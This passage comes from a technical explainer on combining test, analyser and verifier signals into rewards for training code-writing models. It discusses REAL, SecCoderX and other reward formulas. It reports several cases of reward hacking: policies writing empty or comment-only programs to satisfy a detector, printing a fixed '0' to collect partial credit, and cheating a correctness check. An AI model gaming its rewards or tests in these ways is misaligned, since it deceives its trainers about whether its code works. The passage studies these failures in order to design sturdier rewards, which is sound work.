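                       = 0.036 / 0.162
                       = 22%
```

Before the warning, the probability that the program was bad was 60 / 690, or 8.7%. The warning more than doubles that probability, but the program is still probably good. A reward that penalised every such program would penalise 3.5 good programs for each bad one.

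The calculation assumes that the two signals make their mistakes independently. They may not, because a bad program that passes its tests may have a subtle defect that the analyser is also likely to miss. If the analyser flagged only 20% of those programs, the last row would contain 12 bad programs and 126 good ones. The probability that a program is bad would again be 8.7%, so the warning would add no information.

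The answer also depends on what "bad" means. Suppose it means vulnerable to injection, and the tests use only ordinary usernames, so 90% of programs pass whether or not they are safe. Then 162 bad programs and 126 good ones pass the tests but get a warning, so the probability that such a program is bad is 56%. Passing a test is no reason to dismiss a warning about a problem the test doesn't check for.

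Real analysers differ widely in their error rates. Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, report results for 21 vulnerable and 21 safe model-written programs, all checked by hand. CodeQL flagged two of the vulnerable programs and none of the safe ones, while Bearer flagged nine of the vulnerable programs and six of the safe ones. With Bearer's rates, a warning in the first calculation would raise the probability from 8.7% to only 12.5%.

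Analysers also give conflicting results. Dai and colleagues found that CodeQL passed 99% of one model's solutions to BigCodeBench, a set of practical Python tasks, while Bandit passed 75% and Bearer 65%. A trainer who uses several analysers should therefore record each one's result separately.

### REAL: training on tests, a detector or both

*Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest example of a conflict in training. It describes a system called REAL. Yao, Wang and colleagues built a set of database tasks called SafeSQL and trained Qwen2.5-Coder models on 339 of them. One run rewarded only passing tests, another only satisfying a vulnerability detector, and a third both. The next table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's results on 85 held-out tasks, as shares of all programs.

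| Reward | Function: passes all tests | Security: detector finds nothing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.647 | 0.882 | 0.588 |
| Tests only | 0.871 | 0.059 | 0.035 |
| Detector only | 0.635 | 1.000 | 0.635 |
| Tests and detector | 0.859 | 1.000 | 0.859 |

Training on tests alone produced 19 more working programs, but the number that satisfied the detector fell from 75 to 5. With both signals, all 85 programs satisfied the detector and 73 worked, one fewer than with tests alone. So the two goals were compatible on these tasks, as long as the reward included both.

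The untrained model's results did not suggest that the collapse would happen. According to the published shares, the detector flagged 10 of the model's 85 programs. Five of those 10 (50%) passed the tests, compared with 50 of the 75 unflagged programs (67%). Although unflagged programs were more likely to pass, training on the tests made nearly all of the model's programs unsafe by the detector's standard.

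Ten flagged programs are too few to establish much, but the two smaller models, with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. After training on tests alone, only four and seven of their 85 programs, respectively, passed the detector's checks. The similar results suggest that something in the tasks favoured unsafe code, rather than that the models drifted at random.

Yao and colleagues do not explain this. One possibility is that a parameterised query is easier to get wrong, because the program stops with an error if the number of values doesn't match the number of placeholders. REAL penalises such errors heavily.

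### How REAL computes its reward

The detector looks for 18 types of weakness across REAL's two security benchmarks. To find injection flaws, it first rewrites the program so that each variable is assigned only once, which makes data easier to follow. It then runs a taint analysis from user input to database calls.

Yao and colleagues deliberately made the detector cautious, so it misses fewer vulnerabilities but raises more false alarms. This pushes the policy towards code that is easy to check. For program C, the policy could avoid the false alarm by switching to a parameterised query, which works just as well. Caution does more harm when a task requires the flagged construct, as with the BaxBench servers that must accept connections from any address.

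The reward combines the detector's verdict with the share of tests passed:

```
r_quality  = 1 if the detector finds nothing, otherwise 0
r_function = tests passed / all tests
reward     = α · r_quality + (1 − α) · r_function
reward     = −1 if the program does not run
```

The weight α lies between 0 and 1, but Yao and colleagues do not report the value they used. They trained with PPO instead of GRPO.

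They also used two other benchmarks. SecCodePLT+ covers many kinds of security weakness and has 164 held-out tasks. APPS+ has 519 held-out algorithmic problems, and there the detector is the type checker mypy, which also reports missing annotations. The results for the 7-billion-parameter model were:

| Reward | SecCodePLT+: tests | SecCodePLT+: detector | SecCodePLT+: both | APPS+: tests | APPS+: mypy | APPS+: both |
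|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.299 | 0.390 | 0.110 | 0.590 | 0.158 | 0.108 |
| Tests only | 0.780 | 0.348 | 0.287 | 0.667 | 0.150 | 0.121 |
| Detector only | 0.341 | 0.835 | 0.287 | 0.565 | 0.944 | 0.541 |
| Tests and detector | 0.756 | 0.829 | 0.616 | 0.667 | 0.923 | 0.620 |

The collapse on SafeSQL did not recur on SecCodePLT+ or APPS+. Training on tests alone produced seven fewer secure programs out of 164 on SecCodePLT+ and four fewer well-typed programs out of 519 on APPS+. The signals in these tasks mostly measured different properties, and training on the tests barely changed security or typing.

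Training on the detector alone can fail in a more obvious way. In early experiments on a different set of security prompts, the policy learned to write programs that were empty or contained only comments, and so had no vulnerabilities. In the ablation, which compared runs with parts of the reward removed, the 7-billion-parameter model lost only one working program on SafeSQL. But the smallest model's share of working programs on APPS+ fell from 19.7% to 4.4%, while mypy accepted 99.8% of what it wrote.

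Adding a reward for functional correctness to one for security does not guarantee working code. In a small pilot of *SecureCodeRL*, which combined the two, Bandit flagged none of the final programs, but only 5% passed any tests.

### What REAL's security scores measure

REAL's main weakness is that the same detector supplies both the reward and the security score. The perfect score on SafeSQL shows that the model learned to satisfy the detector. If the detector misses some kind of injection vulnerability, every program the model writes could contain it without lowering the score.

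The collapse under tests alone is uncertain for a different reason. A cautious detector flags some harmless code, so some of the 80 flagged programs may have been safe. The policy had no reason to exploit the detector, because the detector was not part of that reward. Testing the programs with real attacks would resolve both uncertainties.

Yao and colleagues came close to such a test when they replaced the detector in the reward with security unit tests, which check for unsafe behaviour by running the program. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model:

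| Security signal in the reward | SecCodePLT+: function | SecCodePLT+: detector | SafeSQL: function | SafeSQL: detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security unit tests | 0.634 | 0.470 | 0.847 | 0.894 |
| Detector | 0.756 | 0.829 | 0.859 | 1.000 |

The security scores favour the model trained on the detector, because the detector also produced those scores. A fair comparison would also score both models on the security tests. The function scores do not have this problem, and on SecCodePLT+ the detector-trained model wrote 20 more working programs. It is unclear why training on a security detector would improve function so much.

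Yao and colleagues report no repeated runs. With 85 tasks, the function score of 0.859 is uncertain by about 0.07 in either direction, before allowing for differences between training runs. This uncertainty makes small differences on SafeSQL hard to interpret, but it cannot explain a fall from 75 secure programs to 5.

### Evidence from other security methods

Many other methods for making models write secure code reduce how often the code works. Dai and colleagues tested four of them by checking security and function on the same programs. SVEN and SafeCoder train the model on secure and insecure examples, CodeGuard+ changes how the model chooses each token, and PromSec rewrites the prompt.

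On BigCodeBench, a DeepSeek-Coder model originally wrote about 146 programs that worked but were insecure. Each method turned between 20 and 69 of these into programs that drew no warnings but failed their tests. Dai and colleagues read those 183 results and found that about 78% no longer contained the vulnerable code. Most earlier evaluations had measured security and functionality on different sets of tasks, so such deletions could count as improvements.

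Yao and colleagues found a similar pattern in their comparison. On SafeSQL, SVEN reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's function score from 0.647 to 0.506, and SafeCoder reduced it to 0.471. But both methods raised the score slightly on SecCodePLT+.

Other interventions have similar costs:

- *SecPI* (2026) reports that merely telling two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o4-mini and o3, to write secure code lowered their LiveCodeBench scores by 4.1% and 6.2%.
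- In *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026), a method that directly edits a model's parameters cut one model's success rate from 38.1% to 24.0%.
- *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* found that earlier methods often lowered a combined score for safety and function by 14% to 54%.

The last of these also describes a method that raised the combined score by about 10%. The method rewards programs for staying close to the original model's output in length and structure, which discourages deleting code.

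Several other studies found little or no loss of correctness. *An Exploratory Study on Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Secure Code Generation* (2024) found none on the multilingual benchmark HumanEval-X, but it compared the models separately on each of 164 tasks, which could easily miss a small loss spread across many tasks. *DeepGuard* (2026) reports that its training largely preserved correctness, and that 80.8% of one model's programs were both secure and correct, compared with 70.5% for SVEN. *SecCodePRM* (2026) used a trained security model to guide generation and found that functional correctness and security both improved, by 11 and 13 points respectively.

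The closest independent test of REAL's approach is in *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026). Kadam trained two Gemma 4 models with GRPO, rewarding code for passing tests and drawing no warnings from general analysers. For the baseline, the untrained model made four attempts per task, and a program picked the best using the public tests and analyser warnings. The trained models also had four attempts.

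| Measure | 31B: untrained | 31B: trained | 26B: untrained | 26B: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs with a security warning (lower is better) | 35.6% | 27.7% | 38.3% | 28.9% |
| Working and secure on CWEval | 55.4% | 56.2% | 50.4% | 53.2% |
| Working and secure on BaxBench | 40.1% | 38.2% | 37.1% | 38.5% |

Training clearly reduced the warnings. CWEval and BaxBench check security by running the programs, and no difference on either benchmark exceeds the 95% margin of error, which is 7 to 8 points for CWEval and about 4 for BaxBench. Security could therefore have improved moderately, but the drop in warnings is not good evidence that it did.

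Kadam also found no consistent loss of functional correctness. Compared with the same baseline, the larger model lost 5.7 points on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, while the smaller one gained 6.5. Neither model's score changed detectably on problems from programming contests held after the models' training cutoff.

Kadam's experiment was not an exact replication. It used larger models, different analysers and a different training algorithm, and did not train on tests alone, so it cannot show whether the SafeSQL collapse would happen elsewhere. It does support the concern about REAL's scoring, because better analyser scores did not reliably carry over to tests that used attacks.

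Kadam found the same gap when comparing 29 published security methods with the untrained model's best-of-several baseline. Twenty-three methods produced fewer warnings than the baseline, but only six produced a higher share of programs that were both working and secure on CWEval.

### Measuring conflict before training

A trainer can find many conflicts in advance by running the signals on programs from the untrained policy:

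1. Choose 200 tasks at random from the training set and sample eight programs for each, with the prompt and settings planned for training.
2. Run every signal on all 1,600 programs. Keep the details, such as which test failed, which rule produced a warning and which obligation remains unproved.
3. Run the signals on the reference solutions too. If a signal rejects one, either the signal or the reference needs repair.
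4. Count how many programs fall into each of the eight patterns, and compare the signals within each task.
5. Inspect a sample from every pattern by hand, including the programs that all three signals accepted.
6. Repair the signals that were wrong, and keep those that correctly measure different properties.

The comparison within tasks matters because totals can mislead. Suppose the policy writes eight programs for an easy task and eight for a hard one:

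| Task | Safe programs that pass | Unsafe programs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 6 of 7 (86%) | 1 of 1 (100%) |
| Hard | 0 of 1 (0%) | 3 of 7 (43%) |
| Total | 6 of 8 (75%) | 4 of 8 (50%) |

Overall, safe programs pass more often, but within each task the unsafe ones pass more often. GRPO compares programs only within a task, so a reward based on tests would favour unsafe code in both groups. The untrained model's SafeSQL results could hide the same pattern, because they come from 85 different tasks.

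Suppose 240 of the 1,600 programs pass their tests but draw a warning. A reviewer inspects 40 of them, each from a different task, and finds that 28 of the warnings (70%) are false alarms. The margin of error is about 14 points, so the full set probably contains between 134 and 202 false alarms. Reviewers should judge each program before they see the verdicts, and at least two should read each one, because even experts often disagree about what is secure.

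The inspection also gives a first estimate of how many tasks reward a wrong solution. Rajan argues that trainers need to know this number before they commit computing time. The inspection will miss solutions that the policy learns to write only later.

Conflicts that arise during training are harder to find in advance, because the policy has not changed yet. The trainer can look for them by doing a short pilot run on each signal alone and scoring every checkpoint with all the signals. If test results improve while security falls, the full reward should include both. The pilot may not need the full-sized model, since on SafeSQL the collapse appeared even in a model with 0.5 billion parameters.

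## Combining the verdicts into one score

Even after a trainer repairs the signals, they will conflict on some programs. GRPO needs one number for each program, so the trainer has to choose a formula for combining the signals. The formula determines, among other things, whether a working program with a warning scores higher than an empty program without one.

### Five programs, seven rules

Suppose the policy writes five programs for one task. They are unrelated to the programs with the same letters in earlier sections.

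| Program | Tests passed (t) | No warning (a) | Proof (p) | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | Passes every test, but draws a warning and has no proof |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | Passes every test and has a proof; the warning is a false alarm |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | Empty |
| D | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | Fails 40% of the tests |
| E | 1 | 1 | unknown | Passes every test without a warning; the verifier ran out of time |

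Here are six formulas for combining these verdicts:

```
average          (t + a) / 2
product          t · a
minimum          min(t, a)
gate             t / 2, plus a / 2 if t = 1
gate with proof  t / 2, plus max(a, p) / 2 if t = 1
penalty          t − λ · (1 − a)
```

Under a gate, one signal counts only if the program satisfies another. The penalty rule deducts λ for a warning, and a trainer can adjust λ to keep warnings below a limit. A seventh rule, strict priority, has no formula. It ranks programs by t, then breaks ties by a and any remaining ties by p.

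| Rule | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Product | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Gate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Gate with proof | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Strict priority | 3rd | 2nd | 5th | 4th | 1st |

E's missing proof doesn't affect any of these results. Most of the rules ignore proofs, and the other two reward E because it draws no warning, so its proof never matters. Multiplying all three verdicts would make E's score depend on how the trainer handles the missing one. A, B, C and D would get 0 either way. If the trainer left out the missing verdict, E would get 1. If the trainer counted it as a failure, all five programs would get 0 and the policy would learn nothing.

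Averaging gives the empty program the same score as B, which works and has a proof. D scores higher than both, although it fails 40% of its tests.

In this group, the product trains the policy exactly as the average does, even though it looks stricter. Every program here has t or a equal to 1, so t · a = t + a − 1, which is twice the average minus 1. GRPO cancels the doubling and the subtraction when it normalises the rewards. Under either rule, A, B and C get an advantage of −0.78, D gets +0.68 and E gets +1.65. The two rules differ only for programs that fall short on both signals. A program that passed 60% of its tests and drew a warning would get 0.3 from the average, which is less than the empty program gets. The product would give both programs 0.

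The gate ranks the empty program last, but it treats A and B alike. Letting a proof override a warning separates them. This is safe only if the specification covers the property that the warning is about.

Whether A should rank above D depends on what the trainer wants. If A's warning is about a real injection vulnerability, the trainer may consider the program worthless and prefer the product for security warnings. If it is about an unused variable, the gate makes more sense.

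### What a weighted sum pays for

Unequal weights can correct the average's ranking. If tests have weight w and the analyser has weight 1 − w, A and B score higher than the empty program when w is above 0.5 and higher than D when w is above 0.71.

*Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* (2025) gives more weight to quality than to correctness. The reward is 0.2 times a format score, 0.3 times the share of tests passed and 0.5 times a score from a code-quality analyser. A well-formatted program that fails every test but has a perfect quality score gets 0.7, which is more than the 0.65 for a well-formatted program that passes every test with a quality score of 0.3.

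*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* describes weighted sums as simple but fragile. A signal that gives every program a different score can dominate a test result that is nearly always 0. The survey recommends putting signals on a common scale before adding them, and reporting how the results change with the weights.

*SecureCodeRL* shows how partial credit can add to the problem. Its reward is 0.6 times a functional score plus 0.4 times a security score from Bandit. The functional score is 0.2 for code that parses, 0.4 if it also runs without an error and 0.6 if it also prints something. It then rises to 1 in proportion to the share of tests passed. These are the rewards for some simple cases:

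| Program | Functional score | Security score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not parse | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Empty | 0.4 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Prints "0" and fails every test | 0.6 | 1 | 0.76 |
| Passes every test, worst security score | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Passes every test, no warnings | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

An empty program gets a higher reward than a correct program with the worst security score. A program that prints "0" gets about three quarters of the maximum reward.

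The pilot provides little evidence of how well the formula works. It covered four versions of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, on 20 prompts each. Only one of the 80 programs passed any tests. After supervised training, 9 programs parsed, compared with 3, 5 and 12 in the three reinforcement learning runs. Bandit flagged nothing, so every program got the same security score, and even those that did not parse counted as free of security problems.

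The published rewards don't fit the formula either. The supervised model's average reward was 0.40, which is what the security score alone contributes, but the nine programs that parse should have raised the average to at least 0.45.

*Agnostics* (2025) found that a policy can learn to exploit this kind of partial credit. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model being trained to write Lua received a reward of 1 for passing every test and 0.2 for code that ran without an error but gave a wrong answer. The model often announced a "draft" and wrote a program that ignored the problem, for instance by printing a fixed string such as "0". It scored below the comparison model on both sets of test problems.

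Passing the tests still earned five times as much, but the policy may rarely pass them on a hard problem. Suppose a serious attempt passes 5% of the time, runs with a wrong answer 60% of the time and crashes otherwise. Its expected reward is 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.17, which is less than the 0.2 the policy gets every time it just prints "0".

### When extra reward is harmless

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when a trainer can add rewards without changing which policy is best. In their setting, an agent moves through a series of states and may receive a reward at each step. The trainer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, and adds this reward for a move from s to s′:

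```
F = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)
```

γ is the discount factor, which reduces the value of later rewards. With γ = 1, later rewards count in full.

Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the paper illustrate the idea with a bicycle. Each step loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, the trainer adds 3 points for every step towards the goal. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so riding back and forth forever earns more than reaching the goal. Researchers saw this in a 1998 experiment, when a simulated bicycle learned to ride in circles around its starting point. If a step back also loses an extra 3 points, as the formula requires, each trip back and forth loses 2 points.

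The formula works because the potentials cancel. With γ = 1, the extra rewards over a whole attempt add up to the potential of the last state minus that of the first. If every attempt ends in a state with potential 0, the total is −Φ(first state), whatever the agent did in between. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without more knowledge of the task, no other kind of added reward is guaranteed to preserve the best policy. Multiplying the original reward by a positive constant also preserves it.

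For code, this applies most directly when a policy revises a program over several turns. Let the potential be the share of tests the program passes, and suppose successive versions pass 40%, 80%, 40% and 80%. A bonus for every improvement would total 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, twice the reward for fixing the program once, so the policy could increase its reward by breaking its own code and fixing it again. The formula also subtracts the drop, so the changes of +0.4, −0.4 and +0.4 add up to 0.4, the same as for a single fix.

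Submitting the program ends the attempt, so the program's potential must fall to 0 and the trainer must subtract 0.8 from the reward. Trainers who give partial credit for a final program don't do this, so the theorem doesn't apply to their rewards. The obligation-based score for Dafny proofs, for example, relies on a large bonus for complete proofs instead.

Potential-based rewards also have no effect on GRPO when it uses only each rollout's total reward. All rollouts for a task start from the same state, so their potential-based rewards add up to the same total, which GRPO cancels by subtracting the group's mean. These rewards can help only if the training algorithm assigns credit to individual turns.

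### Gates and products in practice

Trainers add other signals because tests don't measure everything that matters to them, such as speed. Kadam cites an experiment in which 36.6% of the correct programs from a policy trained only on correctness were slow, compared with 15.0% for a method called RLPF.

*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) compares several ways of adding speed to a reward. A weighted sum gives credit for speed even when the program is wrong. A product avoids this, but it can give a correct, slow program the same reward as a wrong one. In the table of five programs, the product treats A and B the same.

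*Right in the Right Way* (2026) compared sums and products. Its reward combines an automatic correctness check with the score from a discriminator, a second model that classifies programs as human-written or generated by the policy. On a bug-fixing task, the choice made little difference, since both rules encouraged small edits. On a task called countdown code, where the policy could easily learn to cheat the correctness check, the product did much better. The discriminator easily recognised the cheating programs, so the product reduced their reward to zero, while the sum still gave them credit for passing the correctness check.

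Multiplying the signals together can't catch cheating that all of them miss. Kadam points out that a program with special cases for particular inputs may count as correct even though nobody could maintain it.

### SecCoderX: a product without tests

*Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* describes SecCoderX, which combines a weighted sum with a product. A trained reward model checks each program for one named type of weakness. SecCoderX uses no tests during training, because writing them for its 24,000 prompts would be too expensive. Instead, it compares each program with the original model's answer to the same prompt.

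```
security   = 2 if the reward model finds no weakness, otherwise 0
length     = 1 if the program is at most 30% shorter or 50% longer
             than the reference
             −0.5 if it is between 30% and 50% shorter
             −2 otherwise
similarity = share of the reference's syntax-tree parts found in the program
reward     = format + security + length
             + security · length · (1 + similarity)
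```

The format score is 1 if the program appears in a code block. The last term, which the designers call the interaction term, gives a large bonus for security only if the program also resembles the reference. The next table applies the formula to a ten-line reference.

| Program | Secure? | Length score | Similarity | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 lines, identical to the reference | no | 1 | 1 | 2 |
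| 15 lines, with a security fix | yes | 1 | 0.9 | 7.8 |
| 16 lines, with a security fix | yes | −2 | 0.9 | −6.6 |
| 16 lines, without a fix | no | −2 | 0.9 | −1 |
| 6 lines | yes | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 line, does nothing | yes | −2 | 0 | −3 |

The formula discourages empty programs, as intended, but it also sharply penalises a security fix that needs a lot of extra code. One additional line changes the reward from 7.8 to −6.6, and at 16 lines the policy would earn a higher reward by leaving the vulnerability in. A negative length score of −2 turns the security bonus into a penalty, and greater similarity to the reference makes the penalty larger.

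Code can also be similar to the reference without being correct. If the original model's answer was wrong, the policy gets a higher reward for preserving that answer's structure than for changing it.

The main result is the effective safety rate, which averages the functional scores of all programs but counts insecure ones as 0. The functional score comes from tests on CWEval and from another language model's judgment on CyberSecEval.

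| Model | CyberSecEval: before | CyberSecEval: after | CWEval: before | CWEval: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 21.0% | 25.8% | 19.0% | 18.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 26.5% | 29.5% | 30.4% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 32.0% | 37.3% | 32.9% | 34.3% |

The reported improvement of about 10% is relative. Averaged over the two benchmarks, the gain is 2.0 to 3.5 percentage points. It is smaller on CWEval for two of the three models, and one of them got worse. The 7-billion-parameter model's functional score on CWEval fell from 60.2% to 56.1%, although its scores on two general coding benchmarks rose slightly.

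In the ablation for that model, removing the security score lowered the average effective safety rate by 2.6 points, and removing the length score lowered it by 2.3. Removing the similarity score raised it by 0.5, because the gain in security outweighed a 5.6-point loss in function. The ablation lacks the most useful comparison, a run that keeps all the separate scores and drops only the interaction term, so it doesn't show whether multiplying the signals worked better than adding them.

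### How errors combine

A trainer who has two pass-or-fail signals can require both or accept either. The two choices combine the signals' errors differently. Suppose the tests accept 98% of good programs and 15% of bad ones, while the analyser accepts 80% of good programs and 30% of bad ones. These rates are invented. If the signals make their mistakes independently, then:

```
require both:   good  0.98 × 0.80               = 0.784
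                bad   0.15 × 0.30               = 0.045

accept either:  good  0.98 + 0.80 − 0.784       = 0.996
                bad   0.15 + 0.30 − 0.045       = 0.405
```

The next table also gives J, the acceptance rate for good programs minus the rate for bad ones. The last column shows where training would end if every error repeated, assuming that half the programs are good at first, rejected programs disappear and accepted programs become proportionally more common.

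| Reward | Good programs accepted | Bad programs accepted | J | Good programs after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 98% | 15% | 0.83 | 87% |
| Analyser only | 80% | 30% | 0.50 | 73% |
| Both | 78.4% | 4.5% | 0.74 | 95% |
| Either | 99.6% | 40.5% | 0.59 | 71% |

Requiring both signals lowers J from 0.83 to 0.74, because the analyser rejects many good programs. The lower J would only slow learning somewhat if errors were random. But when errors repeat, requiring both signals leaves fewer bad programs that the policy can keep producing, so training ends with a larger share of good ones.

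The price is that the policy abandons good programs that the analyser always flags, which matters most when the task requires the flagged code.

Adding the analyser can bring no benefit if it misses the same bugs as the tests. If the analyser accepts 80% of the bad programs that pass the tests, instead of 30%, the combined rule accepts 0.15 × 0.80 = 12% of bad programs. J falls to 0.66, and training ends with 87% good programs, no better than with tests alone. If the analyser accepts every bad program that passes the tests, the share of good programs falls to 84%.

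A weighted sum has the same problem, but it's harder to notice. With equal weights, the average reward for a bad program is (0.15 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.225, whether or not the blind spots overlap, but the overlap raises the share of bad programs that get the full reward from 4.5% to 12%. Changing the weights won't separate those programs from good ones, because both signals accept them. The trainer needs a signal that fails in a different way, such as a test that runs an attack.

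### Trade-offs that weights cannot reach

Sometimes no policy does best on every signal, and the trainer has to accept a compromise. Suppose three policies are available:

| Policy | Programs that work | Programs that are secure |
|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 20% |
| Y | 20% | 90% |
| Z | 50% | 50% |

None of the three is at least as good as another on both measures. Policies that no alternative beats in this way form the Pareto front. If w is the weight on working programs, the weighted sums are:

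```
X:  0.9w + 0.2(1 − w) = 0.2 + 0.7w
Y:  0.2w + 0.9(1 − w) = 0.9 − 0.7w
Z:  0.5
```

At w = 0.5, X and Y both score 0.55. At any other weight, one of them scores higher, so Z is not the best policy at any weight. Moving w slightly across 0.5 switches the best policy from one extreme to the other, which helps explain why weights can be hard to tune.

This is a known limit of weighted sums. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) explains that they miss policies where the front curves inwards, and describes an alternative called Chebyshev scalarisation. With this method, the trainer chooses an ideal result, measures how far each policy falls short of it on each signal, and picks the policy whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. If the ideal is 100% on both measures and the weights are equal, the largest shortfall is 0.8 for X and Y and 0.5 for Z, so Z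 wins.

*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows that weighted sums can overcome this limit and reach the whole front if policies may choose at random. Using X for half the programs and Y for the other half gives 55% on both measures, which beats Z. Language models sample programs at random, so this result seems to apply to them.

But the mixture is balanced only on average. At most 20% of X's programs can be both working and secure, and the same is true of Y, so the mixture can't exceed 20% either. If Z's working programs are also its secure ones, 50% of its programs are both. A trainer who wants programs with both properties should therefore combine the verdicts for each program before averaging. If each verdict is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the average of their product is the share of programs that pass both. GRPO can maximise this product like any other reward.

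Rules that combine averages are harder to train with. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried several non-linear rules with PPO. In theory, these should have reached more of the front, but they failed in practice, partly because of noise that PPO's clipping could not control. *GraphAllocBench* (2026) had more success with a smoothed version of the Chebyshev rule, which was the most reliable choice on fronts that curve strongly inward. But this rule depends on the ideal result, which the trainer has to estimate during training.

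Conflicting signals don't always force such a compromise, as REAL's results on SafeSQL showed.

### Strict priorities and floors

A trainer may want correctness to take priority over every other signal. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines the best policy under such an ordering as one that maximises the first reward, then maximises the second among all policies that maximise the first, and so on.

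A single reward generally can't give correctness strict priority over the analyser's verdict. Suppose a task has ten tests and the trainer adds 0.05 to the share passed if the analyser finds nothing. The bonus is smaller than the value of one test, so a program that passes more tests always ranks higher. But the policy can still earn a higher average reward by being correct less often. One way of writing the program always passes every test but draws a warning, for an average reward of 1. Another never draws a warning but fails all ten tests in 3% of attempts, for an average of 0.97 + 0.05 = 1.02, so training favours it.

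Strict priority may not be what the trainer wants. On SafeSQL, it would rank the model trained on tests alone above the model trained on both signals because it wrote one more working program, even though it wrote almost no programs that were secure by the detector's standard.

A trainer can instead maximise one signal while setting a minimum, or floor, for another. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, express each requirement as a limit on how often the policy may violate it. For warnings, the penalty λ from the first table would change after each batch:

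```
λ  ←  max(0, λ + η · (share of programs with a warning − limit))
```

η controls the speed of adjustment. Suppose 45% of programs draw a warning, the limit is 5% and η is 0.5. Then λ rises by 0.2 after each batch. Once it exceeds 0.4, D beats A and B, so the policy has a reason to avoid warnings even if it fails some tests. When warnings fall below the limit, λ falls too. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) gives a similar algorithm for GRPO, in which λ rises while a secondary reward is below its target.

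Girgis and colleagues report that their method met its limits more closely than the alternatives did and performed as well or better on the main task. They tested it on a grid world, simulated driving and mathematics, but not on code.

A limit is easier to choose than a weight, because a trainer can say what share of warnings is acceptable without knowing how many passed tests should offset a warning. But the limit applies to the average, so a 5% limit on injection vulnerabilities still allows them in one of every 20 programs. Applying thresholds step by step can also go wrong. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives an example in which an agent discards actions below a threshold on one objective, picks the best remaining action on another, and ends up with a worse policy than one that was available.

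False alarms are a greater risk for code. Suppose 20% of tasks require something that the analyser flags, but the trainer allows warnings on only 5% of programs. The policy can't meet the limit by writing working code, so λ keeps rising. Once λ exceeds 1, the empty program C scores higher than the working programs A and B. The policy can then meet the limit by writing empty programs for those tasks.

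To avoid this, the trainer should run the analyser on the reference solutions and set the limit no lower than their warning rate. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* recommends treating correctness as a constraint too, so that other rewards cannot compensate for failed tests. In the example, a program that failed its tests would then earn nothing for having no warnings.

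## Balancing the signals in the training update

The designer gives each signal a weight. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, after which the signals may affect the policy in proportions quite different from their weights.

### Written weights and effective weights

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of n signals. The advantage of rollout i splits into one term for each signal:

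```
R_i = w_1 · r_1,i + … + w_n · r_n,i
A_i = [ w_1 · (r_1,i − mean(r_1)) + … + w_n · (r_n,i − mean(r_n)) ] / std(R)
```

The divisor is the same for every signal, so a signal's influence depends on its weight multiplied by how much it varies within the group. Its effective weight is its share of these products:

```
e_k = w_k · std(r_k) / ( w_1 · std(r_1) + … + w_n · std(r_n) )
```

In the next table, the designer has given tests a weight of 0.6 and the analyser and verifier 0.2 each.

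| Program | Tests passed | No warning | Proof | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 0.68 | −1.25 |
| B | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.94 | +1.25 |
| C | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.88 | +0.67 |
| D | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0.74 | −0.67 |

The standard deviations are 0.05 for tests, 0.5 for the analyser and 0 for the verifier. Multiplying each by its written weight gives 0.03, 0.1 and 0, so the effective weights are 23%, 77% and 0%. The analyser has more than three times the tests' influence, even though its written weight is a third of theirs. The verifier has no influence because all four programs have a proof, so its score is the same for each.

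This may be reasonable, because the written weights set how the signals trade off, and under them a warning lowers the reward more than failing a tenth of the tests. But the designer may not have intended the analyser to determine most of the update, and the balance changes from group to group. If two programs passed every test and two passed none, tests would have 75% of the influence and the analyser 25%.

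Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) measured such an imbalance in *Two is better than one*. They trained models without external checks, using one reward for answers that agreed with the model's other attempts and another for the model's confidence in each token. When they added the rewards before normalising, the confidence reward dominated the gradient (the direction and size of the change to the model) by roughly ten to one, and accuracy fell. Neither reward checks code, but the imbalance came from a difference in numerical scale, which can occur between any two signals.

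### What GRPO loses by adding first

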